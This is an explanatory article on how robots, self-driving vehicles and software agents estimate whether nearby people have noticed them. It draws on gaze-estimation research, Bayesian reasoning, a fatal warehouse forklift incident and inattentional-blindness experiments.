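# How machines infer whether people nearby have noticed them

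## What it means to have noticed a machine

Robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents now act close to people who may not have noticed them. Awareness inference is the problem of working out, from what a machine can sense, whether a particular person has noticed it. Noticing means registering that the machine is there, whether by sight, hearing or memory. Engineers want to know this because a person can deliberately step out of a vehicle's way only if they know it is there.

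A warehouse worker carrying a box walks up a side aisle towards the main one, where a self-driving cart is taking stock to the loading dock. Their paths will cross in a few seconds. The cart can slow down, sound a signal or continue. Slowing down wastes time and signalling adds needless noise if she has seen the cart and intends to wait, but continuing may injure her if she has not seen it.

Warehouses and factories are quickly adding autonomous mobile robots, according to *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026), and many of these robots don't estimate whether people have noticed them. According to *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (Haug, Stippel and colleagues, 2025), the robots commonly treat every person as a moving obstacle, and slow, stop or take a wide detour whenever someone enters their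 route.

A self-driving car also needs to judge whether a pedestrian who may be about to step off the kerb has noticed it. *MAAD* (2021) estimates whether a driver has noticed a hazard outside, using video of the scene and noisy measurements of where the driver looks. When a program has a message for a user whose mind may be on other work, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) weighs the value of an alert against the disruption it would cause.

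### From visible to giving way

Before a worker stops for a cart, the cart must be visible to her, which means that it is in her field of view (the area she could see from her position and the direction she is facing) and that nothing blocks her line of sight. She must then look towards it, notice it, understand what it will do, and agree to give way. Designers often measure one of these steps and assume the rest, but any step can succeed while the next fails.

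Someone reading a label on a shelf may not look at a cart at the edge of her view, even though she could see it. Haug and colleagues simulated a similar situation in a warehouse, where a virtual worker turned its head from time to time as it walked across a robot's route. Their software gave an "awareness score" of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot was about three metres away and near the edge of the worker's view, and 0.88 when the worker's head pointed almost straight at the robot.

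People may also look at an object without noticing it because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Situation Awareness*, a National Academies chapter on helmet-mounted displays for infantry soldiers, raises the concern that a soldier will fix on the display in front of his eye and miss what is happening beyond it. Similarly, a worker reading her next order on a headset may miss the cart even when it is straight ahead of her, behind the text.

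A death in December 2015 shows that a person can notice a machine without realizing what it will do. A driverless forklift at a water bottling company stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstacle, probably a strip of torn plastic wrap hanging from its own forks. According to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, a 45-year-old dock coordinator heard the alarm and went to clear the strip. Washington State's investigators reported in eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) that he was likely bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the field that the sensors covered. He had not pressed the emergency stop, although the manufacturer's manual required it. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and the forks came down on him. He knew the machine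 was there, but he may never have learned that pulling the plastic away would restart it, or he may have known and not thought of it.

People often notice a machine without understanding what it will do. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth in a hallway two metres wide while a robot came at them head-on, so they almost certainly noticed it. Yet participants called the robot "hard to predict" and "almost always in my way" when its software avoided collisions but did nothing to show its intentions. Motion that made the robot's destination plain didn't help. It got the lowest mean rating for competence, 4.62 on a nine-point scale, against 5.75 for the best of the five methods. The two best-rated methods showed which side the robot would pass on and adapted to the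 person's own path, and people also walked more smoothly with them. Ratings of how quickly people could tell where the robot was going did not differ reliably, but in a corridor the destination is obvious, and a walker needs to know which side the robot will take.

Lights did no better in an earlier hallway test. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a robot with LED turn signals, with distances and speeds set so that the robot and a person would get in each other's way unless the person reacted to the signal. Participants could not understand the signals, and the conflicts remained.

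Finally, a person can understand what a machine is about to do and still not give way to it. Our worker knows that the cart is about to cross her aisle, but she also knows that carts stop for people, and her box is heavy, so she walks on. Understanding the cart gives her less reason to wait for it. *Off The Beaten Sidewalk* (2020) models pedestrians among vehicles, with separate variables for which vehicle has the pedestrian's attention and whether the pedestrian then yields or continues at the speed they want.

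The order of the steps is not strict. The dock coordinator first noticed the forklift by hearing it, and a worker who saw the cart ten seconds ago may still know it is there even with her back turned. People also turn into another aisle and get out of a machine's way without knowing it was there.

*Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that treats pedestrians who could see a robot as having noticed it. The robot counts as noticed if it is within ten metres of a pedestrian and within 90 degrees of the direction the body faces, or if it is within 60 degrees of the direction of the eyes. The planner's route then relies on some cooperation from that pedestrian. Zhou and colleagues name people busy with their phones as likely to be unaware, but a man who walks towards the robot looking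 at his phone passes the body test, so the rule counts him as having noticed. The geometry establishes that he could have seen the robot, but his noticing it and his cooperation are assumptions.

### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots and soldiers call a person's grasp of their surroundings situation awareness. The best-known definition, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1988, has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the things around one, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean, and level 3 is projection of what they will do in the near future. The worker reaches level 1 when she notices the cart, level 2 when she understands that its route crosses hers and that it has not slowed, and level 3 when she anticipates that it will reach the corner at the same time she does.

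Noticing the cart is level 1 of situation awareness, and understanding what it will do takes levels 2 and 3. The levels don't cover agreeing to give way, since a worker with perfect situation awareness may still walk on. The dock coordinator had level 1 and probably much of level 2, because he seems to have known that the plastic had stopped the vehicle. He fell short at level 3, projecting what the vehicle would do next.

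People differ widely in this ability. The National Academies chapter reports a study by Endsley and Bolstad in which the best pilots scored about ten times as high as the worst, and scores were fairly stable from one test to the next. Nobody knows whether the spread is as wide among infantry soldiers, let alone warehouse workers, but a cart designed as if everyone were equally alert puts some of them at risk.

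Critics have called the concept of situation awareness circular, because an operator's mistake is explained by his loss of situation awareness, and the evidence for that loss is the mistake. A cart's reasoning would be circular in the same way if it inferred that a worker had noticed it because she stopped, then explained the stop by her having noticed. One way to avoid this is to measure understanding separately. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people ten short videos each of a four-legged robot and asked what the robot would do next and how confident they were. Some clips had no signal, and others had one signal, several that agreed or several that conflicted. This isolates projection, because everyone watching knows there is a robot to watch, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how many of them would have noticed the robot at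 a real crossing.

### Two ways to be wrong

If the cart's software must decide whether a worker has noticed the machine, a false-aware error is concluding that she has when she has not. The cart continues at speed and the worker steps out in front of it, causing a collision, or an emergency stop if there is still room for one. In Zhou and colleagues' planner, this error also distorts the prediction of where a person will walk. The planner penalises predicted paths that come too close to the robot, but only for pedestrians it counts as aware, so it predicts that someone wrongly counted as aware will step aside when she will not. As protection, the planner accepts only routes whose first stretch leaves the robot able to stop fully before any collision, and it allows for negotiation with pedestrians only further along.

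A false-unaware error occurs when a machine infers that a person has not noticed it, but she has. The cart slows, halts or beeps for a worker who was already waiting for it. Each error wastes a few seconds and causes some irritation. The delays add up over a shift, but needless warnings may have a worse effect. At the bottling plant, employees told investigators that strips of plastic frequently set off the forklift alarms. A worker who has cleared the same harmless obstruction many times has little reason to treat the next alarm as a sign of danger.

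A cart that treats everybody as unaware never makes a false-aware error, but it makes a false-unaware error with every attentive worker it encounters. Given the same evidence, a stricter test for "noticed" produces fewer false-aware errors, which are dangerous, and more false-unaware errors, which waste time. How strict the test should be depends on how harmful a collision would be compared with a delay.

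The death at the bottling plant involved neither error. A perfect awareness detector would have correctly classified the dock coordinator as aware, and the forks would still have come down.

### The awareness estimate

An awareness estimate is the probability that a machine assigns to a given person having noticed it. Unlike a plain yes or no, it shows how sure the machine is. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I*, proposed using probability to link detecting a pedestrian with judging the pedestrian's state of mind. A detector passes on the probability that someone is there, a gesture recogniser uses it to compute the probability of a gesture, a behaviour model uses that result in turn, and the car chooses its speed and steering from the model's output. The researchers judged this link still underdeveloped at the time.

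Haug and colleagues' score ranges from 0 to 1, but that doesn't make it a probability. It depends on head pose, the direction the head faces. The score is 1 when the head points directly at the robot and falls to 0 at the edge of a cone around that direction. A worker who looked straight at the robot two seconds ago and has turned back to her shelf scores 0, though she may have noticed it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns a glance into an estimate. In words, the probability that she has noticed, given that she glanced, is the share of aware workers among all the workers who would have glanced. In symbols, with A for "she has noticed the cart" and G for "her head turned briefly towards it":

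P(A | G) = P(G | A) × P(A) / [P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is the estimate before the glance, and P(A | G) is the estimate after it. Suppose that three workers in ten have noticed the cart by the time they reach this point in the aisle, so P(A) is 0.3. Of those who have noticed it, 80 per cent turned their heads towards it, and the rest heard it. Of those who have not, 20 per cent turned their heads that way to look at a shelf or a colleague. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the bottom is 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The new estimate is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The glance roughly doubles the estimate, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that the worker has not noticed the cart.

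The estimate depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. If the cart is passing under a clock that half of the unaware workers look at anyway, the same glance raises the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.41.

Goyal and colleagues apply the rule from the pedestrian's side, to model what she infers about a robot's intentions from the way it moves. One parameter represents her inattention. When it is near zero, she is certain of the intention that best fits the motion. As it grows without limit, every intention becomes equally likely to her, so she can only guess whether the robot will pass on the left or the right. Even then, the model assumes she knows the robot is there. It treats distraction as a poor understanding of the robot's intentions and does not cover a pedestrian who has not noticed the robot at all.

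A cart that relies on the worker to give way needs the probabilities that she notices it, that she understands it will not stop, and that she is willing to give way. If the chance that she notices is 0.63, eight in ten workers who notice the cart understand that it will not stop, and nine in ten of those give way, the chance that she does all three is 0.63 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.45.

The formula can use several kinds of evidence. Gaze direction and head pose help show whether the worker is looking at the cart now, and a record of earlier glances can show that she saw it and then looked away. Her walk is also evidence, since someone who shortens her stride as the cart comes near has probably noticed something. A reply to a signal, such as a nod after the cart beeps, is stronger evidence because people rarely respond to a cart they haven't noticed. Without any of this evidence, software can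 still reason about what she could know. For example, a worker who came through the door after the cart had gone behind a rack has had no chance to see it.

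## Estimating where a person is looking

A camera on a cart can show which way a worker's head points, and Haug and colleagues base their warehouse score on that direction. Their software computes the score from the images of one ordinary colour camera, at 20 frames a second on a consumer graphics card.

The software first runs a detector that draws a box around each person in the picture, then crops the image to the box with the highest confidence. A second network finds keypoints inside the box, which are body landmarks such as the nose, ears, neck and shoulders, and estimates their positions in both the flat image and three dimensions. One camera cannot distinguish a small person nearby from a large one farther away, so the software rescales the 3D skeleton until its limbs match average human measurements, with shoulders about 45 centimetres across. If someone is 15 per cent smaller than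 average and four metres away, the software will therefore place them at about 4.7 metres.

The software next estimates head pose. The face points roughly at right angles to both the line through the ears and the line from neck to nose. To refine this estimate, the software searches for the head position and rotation that place the 3D points, as seen through the camera, closest to the keypoints in the image.

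The software then extends the cone from the face along the head's forward direction and computes the score from the robot's position in it:

score = 1 − s / (d × tan h)

Here d is how far ahead of her the robot is, measured along the central line, and s is how far it is to the side of that line. The cone's half-angle, h, is the angle from the central line to the edge. The product d × tan h is the cone's radius at distance d. A robot outside the cone or behind her scores 0.

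Suppose the robot is 5 metres ahead of the worker and 1 metre off the central line, and the half-angle is 60 degrees. The tangent of 60 degrees is 1.73, so the cone's radius at the robot's distance is 8.66 metres and the score is 1 − 1/8.66, or about 0.88. The score depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so a robot 50 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side also scores 0.88, although she is much less likely to notice it. The score also falls slowly with angle in a cone this wide, so a robot 41 degrees away from where her head points still scores about 0.5.

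The published formula is slightly different, and wrong. Haug and colleagues correctly count the robot as visible if it lies within half the viewing angle of the head's direction, but they compute the cone's radius with the tangent of the whole angle instead of half of it. For a viewing angle of 120 degrees, that tangent is −1.73 and the radius 5 metres ahead is −8.66 metres. No distance is smaller than a negative radius, so every robot would score 0, even one straight in front of her. This happens at any viewing angle between 90 and 180 degrees. Below 90 degrees, the error makes scores too high. With a viewing angle of 80 degrees, a robot at the very edge of her view gets 0.85 when it should get 0. Their simulation produced sensible scores, so either the code differs from the printed formula or they set a viewing angle below 90 degrees. They do not state the angle they used.

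The researchers' only evidence is the simulated encounter described earlier, which lasted 25 seconds and had no human participants. At three moments they compared the score with the view from a virtual camera on the worker's head, and the two agreed. But the camera turns with the head, so the comparison could not show whether the score is wrong when a worker's head faces the robot but her eyes are on something else. The researchers acknowledge that they approximate gaze from the head alone, and give no error rate.

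### From degrees to metres

Researchers judge a gaze estimator by its angular error, the angle between the estimated direction and the true one. The estimate misses the point the person is looking at by the distance to that point multiplied by the tangent of the error. At 2 metres, an error of ten degrees gives a miss of 35 centimetres, which would still land on a cart-sized machine. At 20 metres, the same error gives a miss of 3.5 metres, about the width of two cars.

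The best gaze estimators now have an average error of about ten degrees on people in everyday scenes. In *FlexGaze*, Li and Soleymani (2026) first trained a model on 3.24 million heads from public image collections, using estimated gaze directions as labels. Existing software guessed what each person was looking at and how far away it was, and the label was the line from the head to that target. They then trained the model further on measured gaze. On Gaze360, a collection of indoor and outdoor images that includes people seen from behind, its average error was 10.95 degrees when a face detector could find the face and 20.33 degrees when it could not. For people using a screen close to them, the error was as low as 3.46 degrees.

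Gaze estimators are less accurate in conditions unlike their training data. The model in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had an error of 10.52 degrees on the Gaze360 image collection when trained on other images from that collection, 15.64 degrees when trained on a different collection with a wide range of head poses, and 24.15 degrees when trained on a third. A cart in a new warehouse is probably closer to the last two cases.

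| Test on Gaze360 images | Average error | Miss at 5 m | Miss at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Soleymani, face found | 10.95° | 0.97 m | 3.87 m |
| Cao and colleagues, trained on a different collection | 15.64° | 1.40 m | 5.60 m |
| Li and Soleymani, face not found | 20.33° | 1.85 m | 7.41 m |
| Cao and colleagues, trained on a third collection | 24.15° | 2.24 m | 8.97 m |

*Gaze Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested several existing estimators on a robot that shared a table with a person. The two best had errors of about 10 degrees, and the smallest median error in locating the person's gaze on the table was 14.57 centimetres. These estimates are too coarse to pick out one small object among several, but probably good enough to tell whether the person is looking at the robot or at the table.

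### What spoils the measurement

Gaze is also harder to estimate at a distance because the face covers fewer pixels. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 90 degrees, a face 15 centimetres wide covers 48 pixels at 3 metres but only about ten at 15 metres, where each eye covers about two. *GazeOnce360* (2026), which estimates the gaze of several people at once from a single fisheye camera, had an error of 10.8 degrees for faces between 30 and 60 pixels wide and 8.05 degrees for faces wider than 150. Li and Soleymani excluded heads under 16 pixels on their shorter side from their training set.

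A car needs to detect whether a pedestrian has noticed it while there is still room to stop. A car braking hard from 60 kilometres an hour travels about 17 metres before it stops, according to *Hybrid Augmented Model for Detecting Pedestrian Attention* (Wang, Zhdanov and Zhdanov, 2026), which therefore uses street images taken from 15 metres or more. At that range, blur, sunglasses, harsh light and small faces often hide the eyes completely. The software estimates gaze when the eyes are clear enough. Otherwise it computes head pose from landmarks on the face or, if it cannot find those, uses a small neural network to estimate head pose from the whole face.

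On 101 photographs, this design gave a valid output 99 per cent of the time, up from 95 per cent for the researchers' earlier version. "Valid" means only that the software produced an output, and the researchers did not measure how accurate the directions were. The software labels nearly frontal faces as neutral and gives no direction for them. These made up 75.2 per cent of the faces in the photographs and belong to the people most likely to be looking at the car. When the software does give a direction, the output does not show whether it came from the eyes or the head.

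That matters because eyes can turn a long way without the head. When Li and Soleymani filtered their training labels, they accepted gaze up to 60 degrees to the side of the head's direction, a limit based on how far eyes can rotate plus some allowance for measurement error. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) tracked people walking near automated shuttles in virtual reality. The gap between eye and head direction was largest when the approach angle was 45 degrees, and gaze data also improved predictions of where people would walk most at that angle.

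A machine that uses only head direction can therefore make both kinds of error. It makes a false-unaware error if a worker glances at the cart without turning her head from the shelf, and a false-aware error if she faces the cart while reading a sign above it. *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals for Measuring Cross-Dataset Cue Transfer in Human-Robot Interaction Anticipation* (2026), which uses head orientation to predict whether people will interact with a robot, includes the caveat that someone facing the camera may not be looking at the robot.

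General-purpose AI models have also mistaken head direction for gaze direction. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, showing them 1,360 images ten times each, after a pilot with 111 models. The models consistently judged gaze by where the head pointed. They date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

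Darkness and sunglasses can hide the eyes at any distance, and in the dark an ordinary colour camera may not detect the head either. In a crowd, Haug and colleagues' software may score an attentive worker near the cart but not the one walking behind her, because it keeps only the most confident detection. A planner would have to treat everyone without a score as unaware.

The cone also passes through solid objects. In the simulation, the camera sits on a post above the robot's base, to imitate a camera mounted on a forklift. Such a camera can see a worker's face over a stack of pallets that hides the rest of the machine from her. She might see only the top of the post, or nothing at all, and still get a high score.

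### From a direction to an object

The direction of someone's gaze is useful only if the machine can work out what lies along it. Most recent work concerns drivers. The obvious method is to estimate the point in the road scene where the driver's gaze lands, then check which object's outline contains it. *TransGaze-Object* (Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty, 2026) compares this with a network that matches the driver's gaze to an object directly, without estimating a point. The network receives the driver's face and the position and size of every vehicle, pedestrian and sign in view, then picks the best match, or the background if nothing fits.

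Sharma and colleagues collected data from 35 professional drivers in dense traffic in Kanpur, India, and tested their network on 14,673 images of three drivers who were not in the training data. The network chose the right object 59.45 per cent of the time, compared with 50.98 per cent for the gaze-point method. It did worst on small objects, which are often distant. Sharma and colleagues note that the small angular errors in published work, around 6 degrees, make the task look easier than it is.

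The network scored better overall than the gaze-point method, but it made one dangerous mistake more often. In 12.62 per cent of images, it matched the driver's gaze to a road user or other traffic object when the driver was looking at the background, compared with 9.24 per cent for the gaze-point method. A warning system that treated such a match as proof of awareness would not warn the driver about a pedestrian they had not looked at. The network scored better overall because it made the opposite mistake less often, reporting background when the driver was looking at an object in 11.68 per cent of images, compared with 23.21 per cent for the gaze-point method.

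Cao and colleagues report much higher accuracy, but under easier conditions. In their laboratory, participants sat about a metre from a screen and looked at 25 points to calibrate the software to them, then looked at objects as the software highlighted them. The software identified the right object 96.27 per cent of the time. On recordings of real driving, where they calibrated each recording on 30 per cent of its frames, accuracy was 84.82 per cent. But the driver was looking at the road in 48,015 of the 55,550 test frames, so software that always chose "road" would have scored 86 per cent. Accuracy was 81 per cent for cars, 64 per cent for people and 47 per cent for traffic lights, though there were only about a hundred frames each of people and lights.

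Part of that accuracy comes from assuming that drivers are more likely to look at some things than others. When the gaze point falls near several candidates, the software multiplies each one's geometric score by a weight of 1.5 for a person, 1.0 for the road or 0.5 for the sky. If the geometric scores are 0.58 for the road and 0.42 for a pedestrian, the weighted scores are 0.58 and 0.63, so the software picks the pedestrian. The weights are reasonable for drivers in general, who do look at pedestrians, but they are risky as evidence that a particular driver has seen a particular pedestrian, because they push doubtful cases towards a false-aware error.

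Better gaze measurement would not remove all of these mistakes. In *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles*, Deng, Yang and Bian (2026) placed points by hand on objects in 400 road photographs to stand in for exactly known gaze, then had software name the object at each point. The two best of five methods scored just over 0.84 out of 1. An object detector gives no answer when the point lands between its boxes, and software that traces outlines may select a wheel when the driver is looking at the car. Rain and darkness made the photographs harder to interpret, although the largest vision-language model identified small objects such as traffic lights well at night.

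Estimating where pedestrians are looking is even harder, because they are farther away and can't be asked to calibrate. In *Pedestrians' Gaze Object Estimation in Traffic Scene Considering Relationships among Multiple Pedestrians*, Tatsumi, Deguchi and colleagues considered everyone in the scene together, because if two people walk side by side and one is looking at the other, the second is more likely to be looking back. Their network represents each person both as someone who looks and as someone others look at, and computes the probability of each pairing. Since an observer can't be certain where a stranger is looking, the researchers filmed people following a script that told them whom to look at.

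With body posture included, the network was right 79.96 per cent of the time, against 51.53 per cent for an earlier method that treated each pedestrian separately. Of 7,996 people who were not looking at anyone in particular, it wrongly matched 1,366, or 17 per cent, to somebody. When two people looked at each other, it got both of them right in only 15.6 per cent of frames, compared with 50 per cent for a version without posture. The possible answers were the other pedestrians, usually three of them, and did not include the robot. The experiment therefore shows that software can identify who is looking at whom in a small group, but it did not test how well the software would detect a look at the robot.

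### Eye contact

A cart needs to determine only whether a person is looking at it. *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* (Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that makes this judgment for pedestrians in street images, using the positions of 17 body keypoints without an image of the eyes. On a standard set of driving videos it scored 85.9 for average precision, a measure of how well it ranks people who are looking above people who are not, where 100 is perfect. A version that used only image patches of the eyes scored 77.4. The keypoints did better even for pedestrians more than 240 pixels tall. For those under 110 pixels, the keypoint score dropped to 78.7. Keypoints mark where the eyes are in the image but not where the pupils point, so the detector in effect estimates head pose and has the weaknesses described above.

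The researchers tested on samples in which half the people were looking at the camera, but only 16 per cent were looking in the street images they collected. A detector's "yes" is less likely to be correct when fewer people are looking, which matters if a machine acts on it. If a detector catches 90 per cent of the people who are looking and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, 90 per cent of its "yes" answers are correct in a balanced sample. On a street where 16 per cent are looking, only about 63 per cent of its "yes" answers are correct (0.144 / (0.144 + 0.084)).

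Four online workers judged each street image, and the researchers treated a label as correct if at least three agreed. Trained on these labels, the detector scored 96.2 on images not used in training. It therefore closely matched human judgments of the same photographs in cases clear enough for most of the workers to agree, but nobody asked the pedestrians where they had been looking.

*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) found that over 90 per cent of people could not determine a driver's gaze from 15 metres away. Many who said they could see well enough to answer were wrong. A driver's gaze is harder to judge through a windscreen than a pedestrian's in the open, but a detector that matches human judges at long range may still be reproducing their guesses.

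### What a perfect measurement would establish

If every worker wore eye-tracking glasses accurate to a fraction of a degree, and the cart received their readings along with a map of the racks, it could determine which object each worker was looking at every moment, but not whether she had noticed it. Deng and colleagues point to crashes in which drivers looked straight at a hazard and failed to see it.

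A person who does not look directly at something may still have noticed it. Cao and colleagues cite an on-road eye-tracking study in which drivers looked within 2 degrees of relevant road users more often than irrelevant ones (72.8 per cent against 27.8 per cent). Drivers may have noticed some of the road users they did not look at directly through peripheral vision, but eye tracking cannot show which ones.

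In the earlier example, a glance raised the estimated probability that a worker had noticed the cart from 0.30 to 0.63. Even if a perfect sensor confirmed the glance, the estimate would still be 0.63, because some workers glance towards the cart without noticing it.

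## Why looking is not the same as noticing

Psychologists have measured how often inattentional blindness makes people miss what is in plain view, most famously with a film of a ball game.

Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris made a film for a 1999 experiment in which two teams of three players, one in white shirts and one in black, moved around each other while each team passed its own basketball. Every viewer had to count one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman walked through the game, wearing a gorilla suit in some versions and carrying an open umbrella in others, and stayed in view for five seconds. Afterwards the viewers wrote down their counts and answered increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

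In "Gorillas in Our Midst", 192 viewers counted basketball passes in a film while a woman carrying an umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit walked through the scene, and 46 per cent did not notice her. Half the viewers saw versions in which the figures were partly transparent and she was harder to see, but a third of those who watched the ordinary film missed her too. When viewers kept a single count, 64 per cent noticed her, compared with 45 per cent when they counted bounced and thrown passes separately. The gorilla suit was black, and 58 per cent of the viewers counting the black team's passes noticed the gorilla, compared with 27 per cent of those counting the white team's. A worker scanning a shelf for a white carton may therefore be more likely to miss a dark cart than a white one.

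A viewer's task can affect what they notice, even when the picture stays the same. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) showed people a quick series of charts, one of which contained a dinosaur made of green dots. Among people who had to judge the pattern of the blue crosses, 14 of 15 missed the dinosaur when each chart stayed up for one second, and 11 of 18 missed it at two and a half seconds. Among people who only had to watch for anything unusual, 5 of 20 missed it at one second and 2 of 19 at two and a half seconds.

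It is unlikely that the viewers saw the gorilla and forgot it at once. In an earlier experiment, researchers stopped a similar film while the woman with the umbrella was halfway across the screen, so that she was in the last image people saw, and only 7 per cent reported her. For a cart, it hardly matters whether a worker fails to notice it or forgets it at once, since she will not wait for it in either case.

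Asking people whether they noticed anything is also an imperfect test. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports the largest set of such experiments so far, and finds that people who answer no can still, as a group, report the object's location, colour and shape. They also tend to say no when they are unsure. So some of the 46 per cent probably took in something about the woman, but a trace that helps people answer questions may be too faint to make someone stop for a moving cart.

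### Eyes on the gorilla

Viewers can look at the gorilla in the basketball film and still miss it. *The effects of eye movements, age, and expertise on inattentional blindness* (Memmert, 2006) reports an eye-tracking study of children watching the film. The children who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about one second on average, as long as those who noticed it.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes an estimate only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose a cart detects a worker looking at it for one second, and workers are equally likely to look at it that long whether or not they have noticed it. If the estimated probability that the worker had noticed the cart was 0.30 before the look, it is still 0.30 afterwards.

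The result also holds for adults in more lifelike settings. In *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness*, people looked for an average of 1.37 seconds at images they reported not seeing. Participants knew a question was coming, because the researchers asked about awareness after every trial, but they still missed the images.

Gaze is sometimes more informative. Barnhart and Goldinger (2014), in *Blinded by magic*, filmed a trick in which a coin slides from under one napkin to another in full view for about half a second. Many viewers missed it, but the eye movements of those who saw it differed from those of the rest. The eyes have little time to reach a coin that is visible so briefly, whereas the gorilla was on screen long enough for almost anyone's gaze to cross it.

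Experts looking for something important also miss things. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and had 24 radiologists search the scans for nodules. Twenty of them did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate this result. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, writes that 83 per cent of the radiologists looked directly at the gorilla without reporting it, but that is the share who did not report it, and only half of the radiologists looked directly at it without reporting it.

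In Memmert's second experiment, basketball experts and novices differed in how often they noticed the unexpected figure, and he concluded that relevant experience makes noticing more likely. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which a gun lay in view on the car's dashboard. About 58 per cent of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice it.

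### Phones and windscreens

The same review reports that joggers often missed a staged fistfight beside their route while counting how often the person ahead touched his head. It also reports that pedestrians often failed to see a clown on a unicycle or money hung on a tree, and that those on a phone call were the most likely to miss them.

Phone calls are a particular problem for a machine that relies on gaze, because a caller can look anywhere. A worker talking on an earpiece walks with her head up and may face the cart as squarely as a colleague who is watching it. Texting is easier to detect from posture. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) cites observational studies in which 12 to 45 per cent of pedestrians in public places were distracted, and describes a robot that gives people more room when their posture suggests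 they are texting.

*Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) provides the clearest recent evidence from driving. Twenty-four people drove on a closed test road at 56 kilometres an hour, 150 metres behind another car. They read aloud messages of one, two or three lines from a head-up display, which makes text appear to float in front of the windscreen. They also had to call out when the lead car's third brake light came on, which it did for two seconds at a time, and when they saw a child-sized mannequin or a small grey wooden target beside the road.

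The drivers missed 42 of the 576 events and responded late to another 18. They missed or responded late to 5 of 144 events when they had no message to read, compared with 22 of 144 when the messages had three lines. The type of event mattered even more. Drivers never missed the child completely, but they missed the brake light 32 times out of 192.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data for 38 of the 42 missed events. In 33 of those 38, the driver had looked at the object for at least a tenth of a second, and 29 of those 33 involved the brake light.

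The drivers had practised and knew what to look for, so the study probably understates how often people miss things they do not expect. But it may overstate how often the drivers looked at the brake light. The messages overlapped their view of the lead car, and the glasses recorded the direction of gaze. That direction is the same whether a driver is reading text that appears three metres away or looking at a lamp 150 metres away behind it. An error of one degree also amounts to 2.6 metres at the lamp's distance. Some of the 33 may therefore have been reading. A machine that judges awareness from gaze would have the same trouble telling reading from looking at the lamp.

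### Noticing without a direct look

People also notice things they have not looked at. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe an eye-tracking version of the gorilla experiment in which some participants noticed the gorilla in their peripheral vision without ever looking directly at it.

People can hear a machine before they look at it. For *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), researchers put a robot on city streets and filmed passers-by, most of whom were hurrying commuters. Some people who had been absorbed in their phones turned towards the robot after hearing it. They looked because they had already noticed something. A worker may also remember a cart that she saw stop behind a rack, even if she never looks that way again.

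The lack of a glance is therefore evidence, but not proof, that someone is unaware. In the earlier example, three workers in ten had noticed the cart, 20 per cent of those had only heard it, and 80 per cent of the unaware workers never turned towards it. If a worker has not turned her head, the probability that she has noticed the cart is 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.10. If the cart is loud enough that half of the aware workers rely on hearing, the probability rises to 0.21. If that louder cart treats every worker who has not looked as unaware, it will be wrong about one in five of them, and will stop or beep for people who are already waiting.

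### What draws attention

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studied pilots, developed a formula that predicts where people look. It combines four things about a place: salience (how much an event there stands out), effort (how far the eyes and head must move to see it), expectancy (how often something happens there) and value (how much it matters to the person's task). Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, with Wickens among them, give it as:

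P = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The capital letters are the four properties of the place, and the small letters are weights that set how much each property counts. Effort has a minus sign because people look less often at things that are hard to look at. Although P is called a probability, it can be negative or greater than 1, so it is better to treat it as a score. People are most likely to look next at the place with the highest score.

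In the flight simulation software, effort is the angle between the current point of gaze and a place, divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. Expectancy is 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1, for none, low, moderate or high. To calculate value, the software multiplies the importance of each current task by how relevant the place is to that task, then adds the results. Salience applies only while something is happening, and ranges from 1 for a change that doesn't increase brightness to 4 for repeated flashing.

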